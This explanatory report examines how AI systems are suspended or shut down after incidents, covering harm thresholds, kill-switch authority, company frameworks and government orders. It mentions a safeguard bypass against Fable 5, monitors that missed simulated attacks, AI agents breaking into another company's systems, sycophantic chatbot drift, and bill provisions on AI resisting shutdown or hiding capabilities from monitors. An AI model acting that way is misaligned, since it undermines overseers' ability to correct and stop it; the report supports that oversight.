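Most news reports of AI incidents do not mention a withdrawal. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,893 incident records that described some response. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% mentioned that someone had restricted or withdrawn a system, and 33.5% to 44.6% mentioned action by courts, police, regulators or governments. The study used only one article per incident, so it would have missed any withdrawal that came after that article was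 published.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for companies' responses to 962 incidents. Editors of the incident database had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. The editors began tagging in 2023, so they may have missed earlier responses. Even so, Richards and colleagues argue that exposing a powerful company's failure is often not enough to make it respond properly.

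### The case for acting on complaints

Users can report harms that a company never thought to measure. The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a wellness chatbot called Tessa, which gave some users harmful advice. A general safety test could easily pass advice to diet, which is harmless to many people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. After an Instagram user described the problem publicly, the association's head of communications accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation when other users protested. The association abandoned Tessa.

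Complaints also give some power to people who have no access to a company's data. Users of the video-call service Zoom noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. According to Johnson and colleagues, Zoom did not respond until a user's tweet went viral.

Faults that are easy to quote tend to get more publicity than serious ones. Suppose one chatbot insults 1,000 users, and one in 100 of them posts a screenshot. Another tells 200,000 users a slightly wrong dose of a drug, and one in 100,000 notices and posts about it. The insults produce ten posts and the wrong doses two. If one in 1,000 users told the wrong dose falls ill as a result, the second chatbot has made 200 people ill.

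Staff can partly correct for this by ranking complaints by how bad the harm would be if the complaint were true. One credible report of a wrong dose should then count for more than a hundred screenshots of insults. Ranking doesn't help when nobody complains. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh tested crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public learned of it.

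Hostile users can also file fake complaints. If a company suspends its chatbot whenever 500 people complain within an hour, any 500 people who coordinate can shut it off. LeCun raised a milder version of this objection about Galactica when he said people had been "casually misusing" the demo for fun.

The best way to judge a publicised fault is to check whether ordinary users meet it too. Staff can try to reproduce the faulty answer, then look for similar answers in a random sample of conversations. A fault that appears in 500 screenshots but almost nowhere in the sample is probably rare, or appears only when someone provokes it. Staff should still fix it if it is dangerous, but they may not need to suspend the whole service. If the system learns from its users, staff also have to keep hostile users' conversations out of its training data.

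### The case for measuring harm

A company can set a harm threshold before anything goes wrong, when nobody is under pressure to defend a product or calm the public. For example, it might promise to suspend a chatbot if more than 0.2% of its answers are dangerous. An auditor can later check the company's records to see whether it kept that promise. A rule such as "suspend if the criticism becomes serious" is much harder to audit.

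A fixed threshold also treats victims more equally. Richards and colleagues noticed that Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused users, but opened an inquiry within a month when the company had harmed an organisation. Two incidents are weak evidence of a general pattern, but the researchers also found only one tagged response among the cases where government systems harmed the public, even though some involved wrongful arrests. In that response, the Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

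Measurement can catch damage that gets no publicity. Facebook's engineers saw a ranking failure in internal data months before the press reported it. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, asked The Verge how outsiders would "even know" about such a fault.

News coverage may not make a company act on a harm that costs it little. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to US investors. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms spread across the public rarely give any one person a claim against the company. The incidents came from databases built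 largely on news reports, so many had already received some publicity.

However, a harm threshold can trigger the stop too late if it counts injuries that have already happened, as legal thresholds set in deaths or dollars do. Imagine a chatbot with a million users, about 100 of whom go to hospital each month because of medication errors unrelated to the chatbot. A fault in the chatbot then adds ten cases a month. Monthly totals normally vary by about ten either way (the square root of 100), so a month with 110 cases looks ordinary. The excess takes four months to reach twice the chance variation, a common standard of evidence. By that point the fault has put 40 extra people in hospital, while chance variation in the four-month total is about 20 (the square root of 400).

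The company could also dispute the cause. It would have 440 cases instead of the expected 400, and nobody could say which 40 the chatbot had caused. Each patient might have misread a label or ignored a doctor. A company can avoid part of this dispute by agreeing beforehand that an unexplained excess is enough for a suspension, whoever is to blame. Comparing users of the new version with users of the old one would help identify the cause, but it would not be faster, because a test release to 1% of users would produce only about one such hospital case a month.

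### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that rises before injuries do. For a chatbot, the obvious one is the rate of dangerous answers. It still measures harm, but the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

Suppose the chatbot in the hospital example gives a million answers a day, and one dangerous answer in 1,000 puts someone in hospital. Ten extra hospital cases a month would then mean 10,000 extra dangerous answers, raising the share of answers that are dangerous from 0.1% to about 0.133%. If software could judge every answer correctly, a CUSUM rule tuned to that rise, with no more than one false alarm a year, would detect it in less than half a day on average, whereas counting hospital cases took four months. In that half day, the chatbot would give fewer than 170 extra dangerous answers, probably too few to put even one more person in hospital.

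*Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of facial recognition, worked in a similar way. It measured how the accuracy of commercial systems differed by race and gender, counting errors in a test rather than wrongful arrests. Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations cited it when they later stopped selling or using the technology. They also found that outsiders often could not run such audits because they lacked access to the algorithm or to realistic data.

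An indicator is useful only if it tracks injury rather than something that merely sounds harmful, and a company needs to check this in several ways. It can ask doctors to judge a sample of answers without seeing the software's verdicts, which shows how many dangerous answers the software misses. It can also compare earlier versions of the chatbot to see whether those that gave more dangerous answers were followed by more injuries.

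The company should also keep the indicator out of the model's training, or it will repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings.

The link between answers and injuries can also change. Suppose an update leaves the rate of dangerous answers at 0.1% but shifts them towards people with heart disease, one in 50 of whom ends up in hospital after such an answer. Injuries rise twentyfold while the indicator stays flat. Injury counts arrive too slowly to trigger the stop, but the company should keep collecting them to check whether its indicator still predicts injuries.

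A company that chooses its own indicator can also choose one that makes it look good. Meta's spokesman said the Facebook ranking bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics", which is reassuring only if those metrics rise when users are harmed.

### A rule that uses both

In this invented example, a chatbot gives a million answers a day and learns from its users every night. Normally 0.1% of its answers are dangerous. Doctors have checked the software that judges a random sample of 20,000 answers each day. That sample should contain about 20 dangerous answers.

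| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Twenty unconnected users report the same fault within a day | Freeze the learning and investigate |
| Staff reproduce an answer that could seriously injure someone | Freeze the learning and disable the feature or topic involved |
| The daily sample contains 40 or more dangerous answers | Suspend the chatbot, whether or not anyone has complained |

If dangerous answers occur independently, a healthy chatbot's count will reach 40 by chance on about one day in 19,000, or once in 50 years. If a fault doubles the share of dangerous answers, the count will reach 40 on about half of all days, and if it triples the share, on nearly every day. The company can use a much looser rule for complaints, because a mistaken freeze loses only a day or so of learning.

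Suppose 500 hostile users coax the chatbot into saying something outrageous and post the screenshots. The company freezes the learning that afternoon. Staff find 22 dangerous answers in the sample of answers, which is normal, and they can't reproduce the outrageous reply without the same coaxing. They remove the hostile users' conversations from the training data and restart the learning the next day. If the same screenshots circulate again with no new evidence, they don't freeze it again.

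A month later, an update makes the chatbot give slightly wrong drug doses. Nobody posts about it, but the next daily sample contains 63 dangerous answers, and the company suspends the chatbot.

The hardest case is a complaint about something the software does not measure. For example, users might report that the chatbot has begun to flatter them. The software finds 21 dangerous answers in the sample, but it doesn't count flattery as dangerous, so that number can't settle the complaint. Staff have to define what users mean by flattery, then count it in the current sample and in one saved from a month earlier. If flattery has risen from 2% of answers to 6%, the users were right, and the company rolls the chatbot back. It also adds flattery to the daily check, with its own threshold, so that it won't have to wait for complaints next time.

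## Who inside the company should hold the switch, and should a machine pull it?

The engineer on call should be able to freeze a live-learning system or roll it back without asking permission, and a safety officer outside the product team should be able to suspend it. An automatic rule should act before either of them when harm grows faster than people can decide what to do, and restarting the system should be harder than stopping it.

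### Three roles

Companies often give the technical means to stop a system, the authority to order the stop, and responsibility for the decision to different people, and gaps between these roles delay the shutdown. Knight Capital's technicians could have disconnected the router at any moment, but nobody had told them when to do so.

If a company blames an engineer for stopping the system needlessly but blames nobody for stopping it late, the engineer will wait. In a fair review, reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, and they also examine cases in which nobody ordered a stop.

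Sometimes people outside the company have the technical means to stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" at which someone could stop a system, from the chips and power supply up to the software through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control there and may not be the system's developer.

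Suppose a shop builds its assistant on another company's model, which runs in a rented data centre. The shop can take the assistant off its website, the model's maker can freeze the training, and the data centre can disconnect the servers. If the shop's staff find at midnight that the assistant has learned something harmful, they can take it off the website, but they have to reach someone at the model's maker to freeze the training. Their emergency plan therefore needs a name and a working phone number for each step.

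Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive step that will halt the incident and deciding how to check that it worked. Some products already offer a choice of steps. Axios reports that Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

### The candidates

The table compares six possible decision-makers. The speeds are rough estimates.

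| Who decides | Speed | Information | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Minutes, at any hour | Sees the system's data, but little of the harm to users | May fear blame for a needless stop |
| Head of product | Hours | Knows the users and business customers | Usually has growth targets to meet |
| Safety or compliance officer | Minutes if on call, otherwise hours | Sees complaints and test results, but relies on engineers for data | Small if independent of the product team, though fear of blame may cause excess caution |
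| Chief executive | Hours, or longer at night | Broad but second-hand | Answers to investors for lost revenue |
| Outside committee | Days or weeks | Only what the company shares | Small, unless the company can replace members who disagree |
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what it measures | None of its own, but the product team may have set the threshold |

The head of product knows most about what the company would lose from a stop and has the strongest reason to put it off. This need not involve bad faith. OpenAI launched its sycophantic update despite some testers' doubts because users' reactions looked good. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts the company's competitive position.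 EU trading rules reduce a similar conflict by requiring monitoring of the algorithm by a risk team that does not report to the trader. An AI company could give its safety officer the same independence.

Requiring several people to agree makes a stop less likely to happen in time. Suppose the safety officer and the chief executive are each unreachable 20% of the time, independently. If both must approve a stop, there is a 36% chance that at least one can't be reached. If either can order it, the chance that neither can be reached is 4%.

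Letting more people stop the system also makes needless stops more likely. If 20 people can each stop it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless stop is about 18%. That is acceptable for a freeze, which disrupts little, but perhaps not for a suspension that would break other firms' products. Many people should therefore be able to order the mild steps, but only a few should be able to order the harsh ones.

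### Graduated responses

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams applied this idea to the most capable AI models, borrowing from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They sorted responses into five classes: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting its capabilities, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. They recommended a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for drastic ones. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that these measures depend on thresholds and continuous monitoring.

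O'Brien and colleagues left each company to decide how to divide authority but suggested sharing it. Their model was Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to pause production. Amazon adopted a version for customer service, in which support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects.

One of their invented scenarios shows how an automatic rule and a junior manager might work together. Soon after 1 a.m., a chatbot starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When 3% of answers have drawn a complaint, software cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, but those customers keep getting wrong answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that the service has been hacked. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team leader, following a written plan, shuts the model down without waking them.

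The scenario also shows a weakness in the automatic limit. Only about one faulty answer in ten reaches a person who can complain, because software handles the rest. Complaints therefore can't reach 3% of all answers until about 30% are faulty, even if everyone who sees a bad answer complains. The team leader's authority matters because people may have good reason to act before complaints reach such a limit.

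### When the machine should act first

An automatic stop saves the harm that would occur while people decide, but it also acts on false alarms that people might have dismissed. Let h be the harm per hour that the stop would prevent, H the hours people take to decide, F the cost of a false stop until someone reverses it, and k the number of false alarms for each real one. Automation is worthwhile when

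h·H > k·F.

The left side is the harm the machine prevents by not waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from its mistakes per real fault. If the left side is larger, the rule should stop the system and a person should review the stop afterwards. The formula assumes that people would eventually make the right decision. If they often dismiss real alarms, the case for automation is stronger.

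Knight Capital's 45-minute delay cost it about $460 million. If a needless halt of its router would have cost $5 million in lost business and compensation, an automatic stop would have been worthwhile even with 90 false alarms for every real one.

Now suppose a chatbot slowly drifts towards flattery, doing $2,000 of harm an hour, and staff take 12 hours to decide what to do, so waiting for them costs $24,000. If a mistaken suspension costs $500,000, automatic suspension loses money even with only one false alarm for every 20 real ones. But if a mistaken rollback costs $5,000, automatic rollback is worthwhile with up to four false alarms for each real one. Whether to automate therefore depends on the step as well as the fault. For a freeze, h should include only the harm that further learning would add, because a freeze leaves the faulty version serving users.

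Automation also saves little time when the drift is slow, because most of the delay comes from detecting it. If detection takes three weeks, a 12-hour human decision adds only about 2%. The company would gain more from measuring flattery better.

A deadline is a compromise between letting a machine pull the switch and leaving the decision to a person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company has a 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts. Staff who are still unsure when it expires must pause the activity, whereas at Knight uncertainty led to more trading. If a fault does $50,000 of harm an hour, a 30-minute limit caps the loss while staff decide at $25,000, while waiting eight hours for an executive to wake up would cost $400,000. At Knight's rate of loss, 30 minutes would still have cost $300 million.

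Under OpenAI's rule, someone still has to answer the alert, so a company could have software carry out the pause if nobody responds in time. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company can now halt the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. The company also stops a training job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. Automation suits that case because the rule is clear and a false stop loses only some training time.

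An automatic stop cannot act on a fault that its monitor misses. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. People therefore need the authority to stop a system even when no alarm has sounded. Monitoring can also add substantially to the computing a system needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

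### What the leading companies have published

The safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly address whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release, and offer much less guidance on a model that goes wrong in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual condition for halting deployment, which is that the model gains a dangerous capability before the company has the right safeguards in place. A chatbot that learned to flatter its users could cause harm without gaining any such capability.

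OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the decision to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, and lets the board reverse it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders first reviews the evidence and recommends steps, preferring those that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, and the chief executive or the designee appoints its members for one-year terms. This prevents deadlock, but it leaves the decision to an executive who also answers for the company's growth.

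The evidence must concern severe harm, which OpenAI's framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that put 200 people in hospital with wrong drug doses would fall far short of that threshold. The framework allows a "fast-track" review for a danger that develops quickly, but sets no time limit for it. It also gives safety drills a lower priority than before, in favour of continuous testing of safeguards. Such tests can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether the person with authority can be reached in the middle of the night.

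OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to addressing the problem of a live system. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which warnings can come from automatic monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams investigate and contain an incident "if necessary", but the section on incidents does not name anyone who may order a stop, and it sets no deadline for one. After the July 2026 incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. An internal team had noticed early signs in late May, and OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

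Anthropic's first policy made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, and to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to that officer. Such procedures should specify who may take a model offline, but outsiders cannot assess them while they remain internal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that April, provides for risk reports and external reviews of them. Reviews can improve a company's preparations, but they are too slow to stop a fault that has just begun.

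Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section "thin" and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability.

### Two models from medicine

Clinical trials separate the people who run a study from those who judge whether it is safe to continue. A data monitoring committee, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, examines the data, often every few months. The sponsor and the treating doctors usually do not see which group is doing better. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

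Before the trial starts, its statisticians set stopping boundaries, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each look to stop the trial. Each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee looks five times, stopping whenever the result passes the usual 5% test, it will stop wrongly about 14% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, a common choice, keep the total at 5% by requiring very strong evidence early on. At the first of five looks, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it only about once in 200,000 trials. At the last look, a difference that chance would produce once in 24 trials is enough. The committee can still use its judgment, for example if an unexpected side effect appears.

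The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the value of watching the right outcome. Two of its drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors expected this to save lives. The trial stopped using both in 1989. In an early count, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on a placebo. Engagement figures can similarly mislead an AI company by improving while users come to harm.

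An AI company could copy the committee's independence and its practice of setting boundaries in advance. Outsiders could approve the boundaries before a release and receive the harm figures directly, so that the product team could not relax a boundary once the numbers looked bad. But a committee that meets every few months cannot supervise a model that changes every five hours, so software would have to apply the boundaries and the committee would review the results.

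A trial also tests a fixed treatment against a control group and has a planned end. A live-learning system may run for years and keeps changing, so evidence about Monday's version may not apply to Friday's. Its boundaries would need a method such as the betting alarm of Timans and colleagues, which limits the chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to regulate medical software that changes after approval. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that finds lung tumours, provided each new version still finds at least 95%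 of them. If a new version found only 93%, the company would keep the old one.

A chatbot company could write a similar plan for its nightly updates. Each update might have to keep dangerous answers below 0.12% and flattery within one percentage point of the last human-reviewed version. If an update failed, software would keep the current version, freeze the learning and call an engineer. This would happen before users received the faulty update, so a false alarm would only delay an update.

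The plan would be harder to write for a chatbot than for the tumour software. Doctors can check whether a scan shows a tumour, but nobody can list everything a general chatbot might learn from its users. A change plan governs which updates a company may release, but the company would still need a separate rule for stopping a version that passed every test and later caused harm.

### Who may restart it?

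Covid-19 vaccine trials were easier to stop than to restart. *Deployment Corrections* explains that either the company or the independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped, or resuming slowly with more testing. Regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

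An AI company could follow the same principle. After a real fault, an engineer should vouch for the repair and the safety officer should approve the restart. If people have been seriously hurt, an outside committee should review the evidence too. A chief executive who overrules the safety officer should have to give the board written reasons.

The proof should cover four points:

1. Staff can explain the fault, or at least reproduce it reliably in the stopped version.
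2. The repaired version passes a test that the faulty version fails.
3. Staff have removed the harmful examples from the training data and any stored memory.
4. The system returns to a small group of users first, with learning frozen until the measurements look normal.

The second point requires many clean test answers. If a fault does not appear in n independent answers, the company can be 95% confident that the fault's true rate is below about 3/n. To show that it affects fewer than one answer in 10,000, staff therefore need about 30,000 answers without a recurrence. The test questions also have to resemble the conversations that produced the fault.

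Whoever reviews a false alarm should be able to lift the stop at once. A quick restart lowers F, which makes automation more attractive. If a needless suspension costs $50,000 an hour, a two-hour review costs $100,000 and a ten-hour review $500,000. But finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that the alarm was false if staff checked only the measurements that failed to show the fault the first time.

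Customers may press for a restart before the company has proof that the model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that service contracts make exceptions for emergencies, so that a company is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it promised to keep it available. They also want companies to plan for retiring a model if no repair is good enough.

OpenAI has made some restarts depend on meeting a standard instead of reaching a date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that many of the company's paused research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. The same approach would suit a chatbot that people use every day, although its developer would face more pressure to relax the standard.

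## When may a government order the shut-off?

A government can order a shut-off when a law gives it that power over the system. The best-known orders so far have relied on laws written for other purposes. Italy stopped two chatbots in 2023 under data-protection law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. The European Union passed rules on stopping AI systems in 2024, and two members of the US Congress proposed their own in July 2026, but few of the chatbot and recommender failures described so far would meet the conditions in these rules.

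### Italy's two orders

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Although this power covers data rather than the quality of a chatbot's answers, a ban on processing amounts to a suspension because a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it.

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, used this power against the companion app Replika on February 2, 2023, and announced it the next day. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites news reports about tests of the app. The authority's president issued the order as an urgent measure because of what Garante Privacy later described as concrete risks to minors. The order allowed no grace period, according to *Italy*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy.

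The order covered only people in Italy, but Replika's maker removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, the change that distressed people on Reddit. Garante Privacy's *AI* reports that the authority returned to the case in June 2023 and fined the company €5 million in a decision of April 2025, which the company challenged. The authority concluded that the company had committed the suspected violations, and it did not need proof that the chatbot had hurt anyone. Until the day of the order, the company had identified no legal basis for processing users' data, and its privacy policy was inadequate, according to a summary by the EU's data-protection board, EDPB's *AI*.

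On March 30, 2023, eight weeks after its order against Replika, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A fault on March 20 had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The authority opened a case after reading about the fault in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

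In April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* announced that the authority would suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, about four weeks after the order. The order came ten days after the leak, too late to contain it, but it gave the authority strong leverage to get the other changes it wanted.

The same power could work better for a live-learning system than it did for either of these chatbots. An authority could order a freeze, forbidding the company to train on users' conversations while letting the chatbot keep answering. Users would barely notice the change.

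### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

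At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models unless the company obtained a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

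Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. As with Replika, an order aimed at some users affected all of them. Whether this happens depends partly on whether the company can tell its users apart. OpenAI had managed to block access only in Italy.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a memo by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product. The department can impose such a requirement on a single company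 by private letter, without consulting the public. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Neither provision is likely to cover a chatbot. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that the department published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The department's best reply is probably that access gives foreign laboratories something valuable if they can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and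 training another model on the answers. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the same rule, even though people can reverse-engineer that too.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

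The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day, after more than 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

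The two sides still disagree about whether this was a false alarm. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave weakness and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The administration maintained that the company had not responded seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. It later tested less capable models on the same task, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

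If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models. The tests do not show that the first hours of the stop were unreasonable, since one narrow bypass can be the first sign of a wider one. The length of the stop is harder to defend, because officials had a narrower option. Blocked requests to Fable already go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there while they studied the evidence, and left the rest of the service running.

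### The EU's rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes rules for stopping AI systems, but most apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The maker must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback loop can keep a recommender from correcting its mistakes. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the maker described the change in advance and included it in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical software work similarly.

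A maker with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A national authority can also order corrections or a recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the maker does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

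The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A general chatbot is usually not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose model behind a chatbot, and it can fine a company that refuses. Recommender systems on the largest platforms come mainly under the Digital Services Act, which the Commission used against TikTok Lite's rewards programme.

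### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department's cybersecurity agency would update both definitions every year.

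The revenue test could exempt the newest models. Fable 5 did not exist in 2025, so it had no revenue that year. Anthropic's coverage in June 2026 would depend on whether officials counted Fable as a new technology or as the latest version of an old one. The same question would arise every few hours for a model updated as often as Cursor's, so the agency would need to settle it in its rules.

Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident", provided that they happened outside structured testing:

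- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

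A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check the company's compliance and report to Congress.

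The agency would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures: throttling, disabling a capability, suspension and finally shutdown, along with moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. Neither the bill nor their proposal mentions stopping the system from learning. If a company throttled a live-learning system as ordered, the system could keep learning from its remaining users.

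The duty to preserve the weights also begins late for such a system. If a company reported on the fifteenth day and updated its model every five hours, it would have produced 72 newer versions by then. Investigators would need the version that caused the incident, so the duty should start when the company discovers the fault.

After a hearing, a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the larger penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and such a company might think it could afford to defy an order for a few days. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

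A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company received a first answer. If a needless suspension cost $50,000 an hour, that week would cost $8.4 million. But letting orders lapse during an appeal would be worse, because every company would appeal.

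### Failures the bill would miss

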